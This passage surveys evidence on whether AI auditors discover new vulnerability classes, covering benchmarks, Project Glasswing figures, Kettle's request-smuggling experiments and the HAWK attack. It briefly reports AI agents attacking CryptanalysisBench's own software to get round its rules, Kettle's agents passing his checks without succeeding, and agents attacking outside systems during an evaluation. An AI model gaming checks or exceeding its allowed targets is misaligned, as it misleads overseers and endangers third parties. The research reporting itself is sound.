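Companies often pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 such reports on 25 systems, for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. The flaws are more varied than CyberGym's. One let a customer of an online service delete another customer's project because the program never checked who owned it. Like the web shop's exposed invoices, this flaw causes no crash.

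Zhang and colleagues varied how much the agents knew in advance. Without a hint, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model found 12.5 percent of the flaws (5 of 40), the best result of the eight agents tested. When given the details of a flaw and asked only to exploit it, Codex succeeded on 47.5 percent. It repaired 90 percent. These are also 2025 models, but the gap suggests that most of the difficulty lay in knowing what to look for, as Shi and colleagues found with newer agents.

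Between those extremes, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* has two conditions with partial hints. In one, the agent gets the type of weakness, as a CWE entry, and in the other it also gets the title of the original report. Zhang and colleagues found that agents did better as they received more information. How much a hint can help depends heavily on its wording. One CWE entry in the set, "Improper Input Validation", could describe a large share of all software flaws, so it barely narrows the search. Another covers only one pattern of path traversal. A title can give away most of the answer, and the title in the deleted project case included both what an attacker could delete and the product affected.

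The Stanford page shows every agent with an accuracy above 90 percent, but it has results for only 28 percent of possible agent-task pairs, so its figures are not comparable with those in the paper.

An auditor looking for a new class of vulnerability would have no hint, because nobody would have named the class yet. It would be worse off than an agent in BountyBench's hardest condition. That agent can try each type of weakness it knows from training, and one of them will be right, whereas a new class would not be among the types the auditor knows.

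Hints can also mislead. *CryptanalysisBench*, a benchmark for breaking encryption, gave agents the published paper that described the attack on each scheme. The paper helped on some tasks, mainly by steering the agent towards an attack it could finish. On one scheme it did harm, because the agent pursued the paper's attack and missed one that needed much less computation, which it had found without help.

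### Breaking encryption and examining processors

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes that did not win competitions to choose American encryption standards. Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that it helped build the benchmark after Mythos Preview found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES.

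Each task is a game with formal rules. A program holds the secrets and answers only the questions the rules allow. The agent has to write an attack that wins, for example by recovering a key or forging a message, and the benchmark runs the attack again with fresh secrets. Any winning attack counts, whether or not anyone has published it.

People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 of these within two hours and 47 when given sixteen, so this part of the benchmark is nearly saturated. The weakest of the five models tested broke 32. When models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before turning it into a working attack.

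The other 142 schemes had almost no published practical attacks, and the models were much less successful against them. With two hours per task, the five models together broke 14 of them at full strength. Fluri and colleagues found that ten of the attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code that came with the scheme, two exploited gaps in the written specification, and only two exploited a mistake in the design itself.

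- SpoC is a scheme for small devices. It skips a scrambling step when a message is empty, which lets an attacker work backwards to the key. Mythos 5 and a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, found this separately.
- KINDI is a scheme for exchanging keys. Its designers left out a standard safety check to save time and published a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an attack that works because the proof is wrong.

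As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before, although both schemes had been public for years. Both are real discoveries, and finding a hole in a published proof is much harder than spotting a missing length check. They still fit the grade "new instance of a known class", because Fluri and colleagues call the KINDI mistake a familiar pitfall, and the other flaw, a special case that bypasses a protective step, is also an old kind of error.

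Most of the models attacked the benchmark's own software after they failed to break a full-strength scheme. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent, opening hundreds of scripted sessions to look for a way round the rules.

ProcReverser tests a different research skill, learning how an unfamiliar processor works by running experiments on it. Plundervolt and several other discoveries depended on this skill. The agents have to find out, for example, how many return addresses a chip can store, or whether it fetches data before a program requests it.

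Lyu and colleagues scored the agents only on those of the 26 questions for which they had an independent answer. On the XuanTie C910, a commercial chip, the researchers could score 16 questions, and the agents passed 65 of 80 attempts, or 81 percent. On a simulated processor, the researchers could score 20 questions, and the agents passed 83 of 100 attempts. On another commercial chip, the agents reached a conclusion on 23 of the 26 questions, but the researchers had no independent answers to check them against.

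The score depended heavily on how the researchers organised the work. A single agent using the same language model passed about 18 percent of attempts. Dividing the job among five agents raised this to around 70 percent. The rest of the gain came from requiring the agents to write down, before each experiment, what result they would expect under each possible explanation.

In one case without that rule, the system found that reading memory in order was faster than reading it in shuffled order, and wrongly concluded that the processor was fetching data ahead. With the rule, the system identified a second measurement it had skipped, took it, and got the right answer. Fogh had made the opposite mistake with Meltdown by missing a real effect.

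A system like this could save a lot of labour in checking whether a new chip is vulnerable to Spectre. Its results are much weaker evidence that an agent could find a new class of vulnerability, because the questions came from known Spectre attacks and an agent would get no credit for noticing other strange behaviour in the chip.

### Why an answer key misses a new class

Under some scoring rules, an AI auditor can get no credit for finding a new flaw. In CyberGym, an input succeeds only if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. If an agent finds a different flaw that the repair did not touch, its input crashes both versions and scores zero. The researchers found some of the 34 previously unknown flaws by re-examining inputs that had failed this test.

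BountyBench can also miss attacks that exploit unknown flaws. It includes a repaired copy of the system for each known flaw, and an attack counts if it works on the original but fails on at least one copy. An attack through an unknown flaw would normally work on every copy, so it would count only if it did obvious damage that the general checks cover, such as taking down the server.

Tests that score only the outcome avoid this. A CTF contestant can submit the flag however she got it, and Zero Energy and CryptanalysisBench accept any route that the rules allow. An attack that used a new class of vulnerability could therefore earn full marks, but the score would not show that the class was new. Zhang and colleagues point out that a captured flag in a CTF proves that an attack worked but doesn't show which flaw it used. To learn whether an attack is new, an expert has to read the record of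 what the model did and compare it with published work, as Fluri and colleagues had to do for CryptanalysisBench.

Even an outcome test limits what a model can discover, because its rules define what an attacker may observe. A class of vulnerability that violates an assumption most defenders hold will often violate one of the benchmark's assumptions too. CryptanalysisBench, for example, keeps the secrets in a separate container so that agents cannot bypass the game through side channels. That is reasonable for a test of mathematical attacks, but if a similar benchmark had existed in 1996, Kocher's timing attack on RSA would have scored nothing, and the organisers might have treated it as cheating.

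### Withholding the answer

One way to test whether a model can discover new classes of vulnerability is to use a class first published after the model's training data ends. The tester gives the model a system with that kind of flaw and no internet access. The training data can include earlier papers on related subjects, since the human discoverers had those too.

Testing models on recent flaws helps to separate skill from memory, but it does not show whether they can discover new classes of vulnerability, because the flaws belong to known classes. In BountyBench, 85 percent of the reports date from 2024 or 2025. CyberGym includes 139 relatively recent flaws, on which Wang and colleagues found no strong sign that models were relying on memorised answers.

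With older material, it is hard to rule out that a model is recalling a known attack. While working on one scheme that people had broken years before, Mythos 5 wrote, "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". A model that knows such attacks exist may present a remembered one as its own reasoning.

CryptanalysisBench includes one test of the stricter kind. In May 2026 Alex Biryukov and two colleagues published a new attack on the mathematical core of AIMer, a signature scheme that won a South Korean competition. The models that Fluri and colleagues tested on it all had training data ending in January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many public values. Each extra value gives the attacker more equations, so the task is harder with fewer values.

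| Public values available | Models that succeeded, out of six |
|---|---|
| About 256 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 150 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 25 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

Biryukov's paper describes a simple method that needs about 109 values and a much more powerful one that works with as few as 11. No model found the powerful method at any level, even where it would have run in under a minute. All the successes used simple methods, but Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 improved on the paper's simple method with a trick it does not include, cutting the number of values needed to about 24.

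So the models devised something new, but it was a better version of an elementary approach, and they missed the idea that made the paper important. This fits the distinction between finding a new variant and finding something more original, but it is only one case. The hardest level was also demanding, since even the published method takes about 33 hours there, and all six models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

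The test was also easier than real discovery because the models knew which scheme to attack and which misuse to exploit, and they could assume that an attack existed. Fogh and the Graz researchers did not know in 2017 that one existed. A fairer test would give the model many systems, most of them without the hidden flaw, and ask only whether any of them breaks a general security rule.

Such tests go out of date because public discoveries will end up in the training data of later models. Too few new classes appear each year to fill a benchmark of hundreds of tasks. Fluri and colleagues recommend adding new attacks while those attacks are still more recent than the models' training data.

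The alternative is to test a model on a finding that its discoverer has never published. This avoids any doubt about training dates, and the discoverer is well placed to judge whether the model has come close. James Kettle, who revived request smuggling, has tried a rediscovery test on AI. But other researchers cannot check the result until the finding is public, and withholding a finding about a real product may leave its users exposed.

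Both methods measure whether a model can find what a person has already found. A model might fail every such test and still find a class of vulnerability that no person would have thought of, or it might pass because the human discovery was easy. To detect an unknown class, researchers would have to let the model search freely and then have experts examine its reports.

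## What AI auditors have found in real software

An AI auditor could find a new class of vulnerability in real software, because nobody knows in advance what a search will find. Since 2024, AI auditors have searched operating systems, browsers, encryption libraries and hundreds of smaller projects. The vulnerabilities made public from these searches overwhelmingly belong to known classes, partly because of how people set up the searches and recorded the results.

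### Old flaws in well-tested code

Google's Big Sleep, one of the first of these auditors, found memory errors in the database engine SQLite in 2024. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, checks claims about AI auditors against public vulnerability records. It counts 87 flaws that Big Sleep had reported by October 2026, 82 of which developers had fixed.

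In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve flaws that its developers had not known about. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company AISLE, which says its AI system found all twelve. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, although several teams had audited the code since then and fuzzers had run on it for millions of processor-hours. The most serious was a buffer overflow that an attacker might be able to exploit remotely. AISLE's system also wrote the fixes that OpenSSL accepted for five of the flaws.

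Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to find a buffer overflow that had been in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code for 23 years. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old integer overflow in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

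Public records show the same trend. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. The researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 percent of those elsewhere. Much of the increase also follows the rise in reports of all kinds.

A flaw that went unnoticed for years was hard to find, but its age doesn't make it a new kind of flaw. Programmers knew about buffer overflows well before the faulty Linux code was written in 2003, so this was a new instance of a known class. These finds suggest that AI auditors are unusually thorough at applying existing ideas.

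### What the Glasswing numbers count

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, but Anthropic publishes totals for its own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

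| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number of candidates is the largest figure but the least informative, because a candidate can be any distinct crash or any suspicion a model has written down. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to developers without this outside review, sometimes because the developers had asked for unreviewed findings.

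According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that developers are unlikely to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much harsher assessment and puts the number of fixed flaws at 217. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, attributes the gap between that figure and the total of 629 to different ways of counting. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which developers have since released a patch. By either count, few reports have led to repairs so far, which limits how much the search has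 made software more secure.

VulnCheck also looked for Anthropic's name in other public sources and found 442 CVEs, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 CVE records from January to October 2026 that name any AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. The 2,290 figure is a lower bound, since most records do not name a tool. Total CVE records for the same ten months rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026.

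Anyone looking for new classes should concentrate on the 6,009 confirmed findings, because a human expert has examined each of them.

### Better models or bigger searches

A rise in the number of vulnerabilities found does not necessarily mean that models have become better at discovery. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI separated discovery from exploit writing. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

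The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

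*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the Glasswing companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese group, an increase of about 36 flaws per company each month. This is good evidence that the programme led to more finds, because an industry-wide trend would have affected both groups. But it does not answer Epoch's question, because the companies received a better model and a reason to search harder at the same time.

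The developers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools when Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026) writes in *The First CVE Wave* that the project's security team accepted one, of low severity, and considered the others false alarms or ordinary bugs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

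A later batch of reports from Anthropic did no better. VulnCheck says that curl had published 34 of them by November, of which it had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and left nine undecided. But the share of reports confirmed varies widely between projects, and Lbath and colleagues cite figures from about 5 percent for the reports curl received in 2025 to 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

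Curl is also a useful place to look for new kinds of flaw, because an auditor that could recognise them should still find some after earlier tools have removed most flaws of known kinds. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. But curl may contain no flaws of an unknown kind, and it is only one project.

Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, which gave Mozilla's developers many examples to judge it by. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

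### The kinds of flaw

In July 2026 the security company Securin compared 186 AI-found CVEs with all 40,323 CVEs published so far that year. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, reports that memory corruption accounted for 50.1 percent of the weakness types in the AI-found set and 18.4 percent in the full set. Injection flaws accounted for 4.2 percent in the AI-found set and 23.0 percent in the full set.

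These figures need some caution because, further down the same page, Verma gives the shares for memory corruption as 57.7 and 19.0 percent without explaining the difference. The sample is also small compared with that of VulnCheck, which had identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of the year, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Verma also finds that attackers are about four times as likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws as others, while VulnCheck's larger sample shows no difference.

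Mosk's research confirms the figure for flaws in general. Using official records from January 2024 to October 2026, he classes 18.7 percent of flaws with a known type as memory errors. The AI figure has weaker support, but Anthropic's own list points the same way. By 2 November Anthropic had published details of 95 CVE records from its search, each with a label for the kind of flaw. They fall into these groups:

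| Kind of flaw | Records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 65 | Writing past the end of a buffer |
| Checks of identity, permission or cryptography | 14 | Accepting a forged certificate |
| Injection | 6 | SQL injection |
| File paths and links | 3 | Path traversal |
| Other | 7 | An endless loop that hangs a server |

Memory errors make up 68 percent of the list. Four of the 95 records duplicate others, and removing them changes the share by about one percentage point.

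AI auditors find a disproportionate number of memory errors, but the gap is smaller than Securin's comparison with all CVEs suggests. Mosk found that before Glasswing began, memory errors made up 33 percent of flaws at the companies that would join, compared with 15.5 percent at other companies outside China. The Glasswing companies make operating systems, browsers and network software, largely in programming languages that leave memory management to the programmer. A third of the flaws at the other companies came from three organisations that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications, where injection is more common. AI auditors have mostly examined the kinds of software that the Glasswing companies make, so a fair baseline for them is probably nearer 33 percent than 18 percent.

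Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records rose in 2026 in every class of vulnerability. If AI caused much of that rise, as seems likely, the AI auditors that companies run privately on their own code may be finding a wider mix of vulnerabilities than has been publicly credited to AI.

The 30 records outside the memory group matter more to the question of novelty, because many of these flaws would not crash a program. One let an attacker forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept. Another let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat. To find such flaws, an auditor has to work out what the program is supposed to guarantee.

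The vulnerabilities that AI auditors have found still look like familiar mistakes. One of wolfSSL's signature checks failed to reject values of zero, which made forgery possible, and Java had the same kind of flaw in 2022. The most unusual may be a flaw in the social network software Mastodon that let an attacker restructure a signed message without invalidating the signature. It seems to resemble signature wrapping, an attack that researchers described for another data format in 2005, so it could reasonably be graded a "new variant". Anthropic labels one record "other", but its title describes a stack buffer overflow.

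Some of the partners' results also count as new variants or combinations. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Human attackers have long done this too.

### The missing processor flaws

Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, published in mid-2026, points out that public disclosures from Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber included no processor side channels like Spectre or Meltdown, and no other flaws in the chips themselves. Arteris sells tools that check the security of chip designs, so it has an interest in warning that AI may find hardware flaws next.

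TREVEX and Domas found processor flaws in 2026, but the published accounts do not credit an AI auditor with either discovery, so these findings do not contradict Arteris.

Arteris gives three explanations: hardware security is a younger field than software security, far fewer chip designs than programs are public, and manufacturers seldom build products from open designs. The second is only partly convincing, because Horn and Kocher found Spectre without access to Intel's designs. The third explains why a flaw in an open design would affect few people, but not why an auditor would fail to find it.

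The absence is also less surprising than it sounds. Arteris counts 566 hardware CVEs in 2025, about 1.2 percent of that year's total. If AI auditors found hardware flaws in the same proportion, VulnCheck's 1,061 AI-assisted finds would include about 12, perhaps none of them resembling Spectre. The lack of any hardware flaws therefore suggests that auditors were not looking at chips, or were worse at finding flaws in them than in software, but it is weak evidence about Spectre-like flaws in particular.

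Such a find could also stay secret for a long time. Horn reported Spectre seven months before the public learned of it, and the Transient Scheduler Attacks were kept secret for about a year. If an AI auditor had found a comparable flaw in the spring of 2026, the chip makers could still have been working on it in December.

The boundary that Arteris describes takes in more than source code. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in Windows drivers, firmware, operating-system kernels and web applications. They found that one way of organising the agents' work carried over to all of these targets. Drivers and firmware control hardware directly, but flaws in them are still software flaws.

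### How the searches shaped the record

People have mostly used AI auditors to read source code. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that 51.5 percent of reports of AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, compared with 5.6 percent of reports made without AI. Most reports made without AI came from people who had run into a problem while using the software. Reading code can reveal a new class of vulnerability if the cause is in the code, as it was with SQL injection, but it could not have revealed Rowhammer, which is caused by a flaw in memory hardware.

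Anthropic's public list covers only open-source software, so a processor flaw could not appear on it, no matter how good the model is.

The oracle also influences what auditors look for, because a model can confirm a memory error automatically with almost no effort. Mosk quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they concentrated on memory corruption because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease". If a model reported an unknown kind of flaw, a person might need convincing that the behaviour was a security problem at all.

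AI auditors still report few injection flaws, although automatic scanners have been able to confirm many such flaws for years, so the oracle cannot explain everything. The choice of targets seems a better explanation here, since relatively few of the publicly credited searches covered WordPress plugins.

The reporting process can also hide or delay evidence of a new class. Anthropic asks outside firms to reproduce each flaw and rate its severity, and each finding gets a label for its kind. A reviewer with hundreds of findings has little reason to ask whether one of them is a new class, and could easily file it under the nearest existing name. Anthropic publishes the label only after the private disclosure period ends. By 2 November its findings had received 230 CVE numbers, but it had published details for only 95. A flaw that affected many companies would probably take longer than average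 to be published, because they would all need time to prepare fixes.

A discovery made with AI may also be credited only to a person. Garrity describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, which the researcher Naveen Sunkavally found after a few simple prompts to Claude. Sunkavally publicly estimated that the work was "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human", but other researchers may not disclose a model's help. Only 43 percent of CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026 name any finder. Somebody could have developed a new class of attack with a model's help and published it without drawing attention to the model.

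Researchers who study the record have not measured novelty either. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by how independently they work and how often their results are correct, but have no scale for how original a flaw is. Their review includes cases from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, chose outside systems to attack and found unknown vulnerabilities in them. Nobody had limited those agents to source code or crashes, so an expert analysis of what they found would be valuable.

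The absence of new classes is still informative despite these effects. Anthropic and its competitors have strong reasons to announce anything unprecedented, as Anthropic did with its model's attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Security experts have examined thousands of findings, and many of those experts would recognise a very strange one. Mozilla's developers examined their results closely enough to comment on whether they included a new class.

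But new classes are so rare that the record might contain none even if AI auditors were as original as people. Suppose researchers recognise five new classes in a year with 48,000 CVEs, or one for every 9,600. At that rate, 6,009 confirmed findings would produce 0.6 new classes on average, with a slightly better than even chance of producing none. The true human rate is unknown, and duplicates among the 6,009 make the effective sample smaller. The published findings therefore cannot show whether AI auditors are unable to discover new classes or discover them as rarely as people do.

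## What happened when AI was asked for new attacks

Most AI audits of real software aim to find as many flaws as possible, but in 2026 several groups instead asked AI systems for attacks that nobody had published. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether AI can discover new classes of vulnerability. One experiment produced a good candidate for a new class within a known family, though a person had to recognise its importance. The others produced new variants, combinations and instances.

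### Rediscovering an unpublished technique

In *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), James Kettle wanted to know whether AI could invent new forms of request smuggling, an attack that relies on two servers disagreeing about where a request ends. He says he chose this subject because, after four years of researching it, he could recognise an old idea that a model presented as new.

He first tested models on a technique he had invented and tried out but never published, so no model could have learned it in training. The technique detects whether a website's front server changes a request before passing it to the server behind. Servers usually reject requests above a certain length. If the front server lengthens requests, they reach that limit sooner, so a tester can detect the change from the length at which requests start to be rejected.

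Kettle asked leading models for a way to detect such changes:

| What the models received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A general question | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out an easy answer | 5% |
| A hint, in the form of the older technique that had inspired Kettle | 0% |
| The hint again, but with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

Kettle had expected the hint to help. His older technique compared how long a server took to respond to names just above and just below a length limit. He had reused the length limit without the timing, but the models focused on the timing and missed the limit. This is anchoring, in which a known idea biases the search towards itself. Anchoring is a serious handicap in a search for new classes of vulnerability, because a model has learned about thousands of old attacks.

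The later result suggests that anchoring is getting weaker as models improve. Even a 30 percent success rate is useful, because attempts are easy to repeat. If attempts are independent, ten will include at least one right answer about 97 percent of the time, although someone still has to identify it. But Kettle does not report how many attempts he made, so the difference between 0 and 5 percent could be partly chance. The test was also easier than real discovery because the question told the models what to look for.

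### Thirty thousand candidate ideas

Kettle then built the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents request smuggling techniques and tests them on live websites. Its first ideas were rarely new, and many resembled his own published work. The best of them were also old, but obscure enough that a less experienced researcher might have thought them original and announced a success.

To get more varied ideas, the system cut 138 technical specifications for web and email traffic into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. It generated a few ideas from each fragment, for a total of about 30,000 different candidates. It then tried them on 30,000 websites whose owners permit security testing.

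For its oracle, the system sent an ordinary request that always got the same response, and checked whether the response changed when a candidate arrived over a separate connection. One visitor's request should never affect another's, so a change suggested a flaw, even if it was of a kind Kettle had not thought of. Oleksenko and colleagues used a similar rule to find the Transient Scheduler Attacks.

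The system found about 700 vulnerable sites. The most successful candidate exposed more than 200 of them, including an American bank's site, and worked on several server products. It came from a sentence about how to read a server's response. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, because request smuggling works through requests. The system's original version of the idea failed on every site, but a simpler version that followed a known pattern worked.

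These techniques are new variants of request smuggling. The AI system generated and tested them without help, but Kettle had chosen the subject, modelled the system on his own way of working and designed the oracle.

The AI agents were much worse at turning a finding into a working attack. They mistook normal server behaviour for success, and when Kettle added checks, they found ways to pass them without succeeding. He eventually moved the final judgment into ordinary code that the agents could not change, which eliminated the false alarms. The system was also tested on live sites, and it accidentally obtained a bank's working access key while developing one demonstration.

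A bug in Kettle's test program garbled a candidate, and the garbled version made a website leak some of its memory. Kettle realised that the system was triggering many kinds of dangerous behaviour but ignoring all but request smuggling. He added a check for unusual responses, which soon flagged a server that sent two different responses to a single request.

Kettle calls this behaviour "response forking" and considers it effectively a new class of request smuggling, because it does not rely on a disagreement about length. He has not managed to exploit it on a real site, so it is still a lead. The machine produced the behaviour, but a person noticed the accident and changed what the machine was watching for. The discovery of the leaking cipher machine at Bell Labs also began when a researcher noticed something he was not looking for.

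### Shared-Parser Confusion

The system's most original result came from a later stage, in which a model examined each successful finding and suggested explanations for it. For the technique that had exposed more than 200 sites, the model suggested a general cause, which Kettle named Shared-Parser Confusion. If a server uses the same code to read requests and responses, an attacker can put an instruction meant only for responses into a request, and the server may act on it. Similarly, a shop that used one form for both sales and refunds might give money back to a customer who filled in the refund box during a purchase.

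The model made this connection only sometimes. Kettle reviewed its more general ideas by hand, saw that this one mattered and searched for earlier work. The closest he found was an attack on the Apache web server by Orange Tsai, a security researcher from Taiwan. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai had not extended the idea to other servers. He writes that neither he nor the system would have made the discovery alone.

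PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), Kettle's summary of the work, calls the result "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". The answers to the three questions used earlier to separate classes from instances mostly support that claim. Tsai had described a special case of the cause but apparently not the general cause. The attack got past existing defences on more than 200 sites. It also recurs across unrelated products, whereas the Transient Scheduler Attacks are confined to one family of AMD processors.

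"New class within a known family" therefore seems a fair but provisional grade. Kettle built the system and judged its originality himself, and his employer sells an AI testing product that draws on the project. A stricter judge could say Tsai had already found the class and the HTTP Terminator found new variants of it.

Even on that stricter view, the machine did more of the conceptual work here than in the older cases. The fuzzer of 1989 triggered format string flaws, but people took about ten years to recognise them as a class of attack. In Kettle's experiment, the model found the examples and also described their general cause. A person still had to recognise which of its suggestions was important and check it. Kettle also reports that the model made useful small connections but struggled with larger jumps that he could see himself.

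### The missing symmetry in HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had largely worked out, both on cryptographic methods. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who signed a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, the scheme starts from a very orderly lattice and hides it with a secret transformation. To forge signatures, an attacker has to undo the transformation or find an equivalent one.

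Symmetry can make that easier. A symmetry is a change that leaves an object looking the same, such as a quarter turn of a square. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the hidden lattice could reduce the problem to one of half the size. They had not found such a symmetry, so their work did not affect HAWK's security. Mythos Preview found one, along with a way to compute it from the public key.

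According to Anthropic, breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, required 2^64 operations (about 18 billion billion) before the discovery and 2^38 (about 275 billion) after it, roughly 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the new attack is expected to take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 only as a challenge for attackers, and the versions meant for real use are still impractical to break. Straznickas and Weis calculate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to at most 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to at most 2^182. These limits are cautious, and a less strict method that HAWK's designers use gives about 2^81 and 2^147. Those exponents are close to half the originals, which fits Anthropic's description of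 the attack as cutting the key strength in half.

The figures for HAWK-256 also depend on the counting method. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 2^64 does not appear in the technical paper's main table, which lists a fall from 2^62 to 2^38 by one method and from 2^74 to 2^52 by another.

Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its security but reduce its efficiency, which was the scheme's main attraction. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July.

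According to Anthropic, the search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several AI agents worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly helped to organise the work. One agent dismissed the decisive idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it. The Graz researchers made a similar mistake when they set aside Fogh's idea for Meltdown in 2017, but they took months to correct it, while the agents took hours.

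### Whether known tools make a discovery less original

The cryptographer Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks Mythos Preview applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anybody had before, and that AI is especially good at this kind of work.

People close to HAWK agree that earlier work had nearly completed the attack. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and says finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. NIST, the American standards agency, had also asked researchers to look more closely at the assumption that the attack later undermined.

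Green's description is accurate, but it would also fit most of the earlier human discoveries, including Spectre and return-oriented programming. Few famous attacks would count as original if using known tools disqualified them.

The better reason to give the HAWK attack a lower grade is that it affects only one proposed scheme and does not transfer even to Falcon, a related scheme. Spectre undermined an assumption built into nearly every fast processor. "New variant" is therefore the right grade for the HAWK attack. Mythos Preview used a different symmetry of the underlying number system from the one used in earlier attacks on this type of problem.

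The closest human parallel is probably Cyberus, which developed its Meltdown attack from Fogh's blog post. Mythos Preview likewise supplied what Van Gent and Pulles had described as missing about a year earlier. Following up a published lead is valuable research, but it is weaker evidence of originality than starting from a general question, as Kocher did when he found Spectre.

As with Spectre, several groups reached related results at almost the same time. Hengyi Luo announced a separate attack on HAWK that GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. It is weaker than Anthropic's and uses a different mathematical approach, but its paper is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. Leiden University reports that a human reached results similar to Anthropic's later in the same week, but does not say whether that person had seen the published attack. The published research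 had evidently made it possible for more than one model to find the flaw.

### A faster attack on weakened AES

Anthropic's second attack was on AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data. The common version, AES-128, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best comparable attack on seven rounds dated from 2013.

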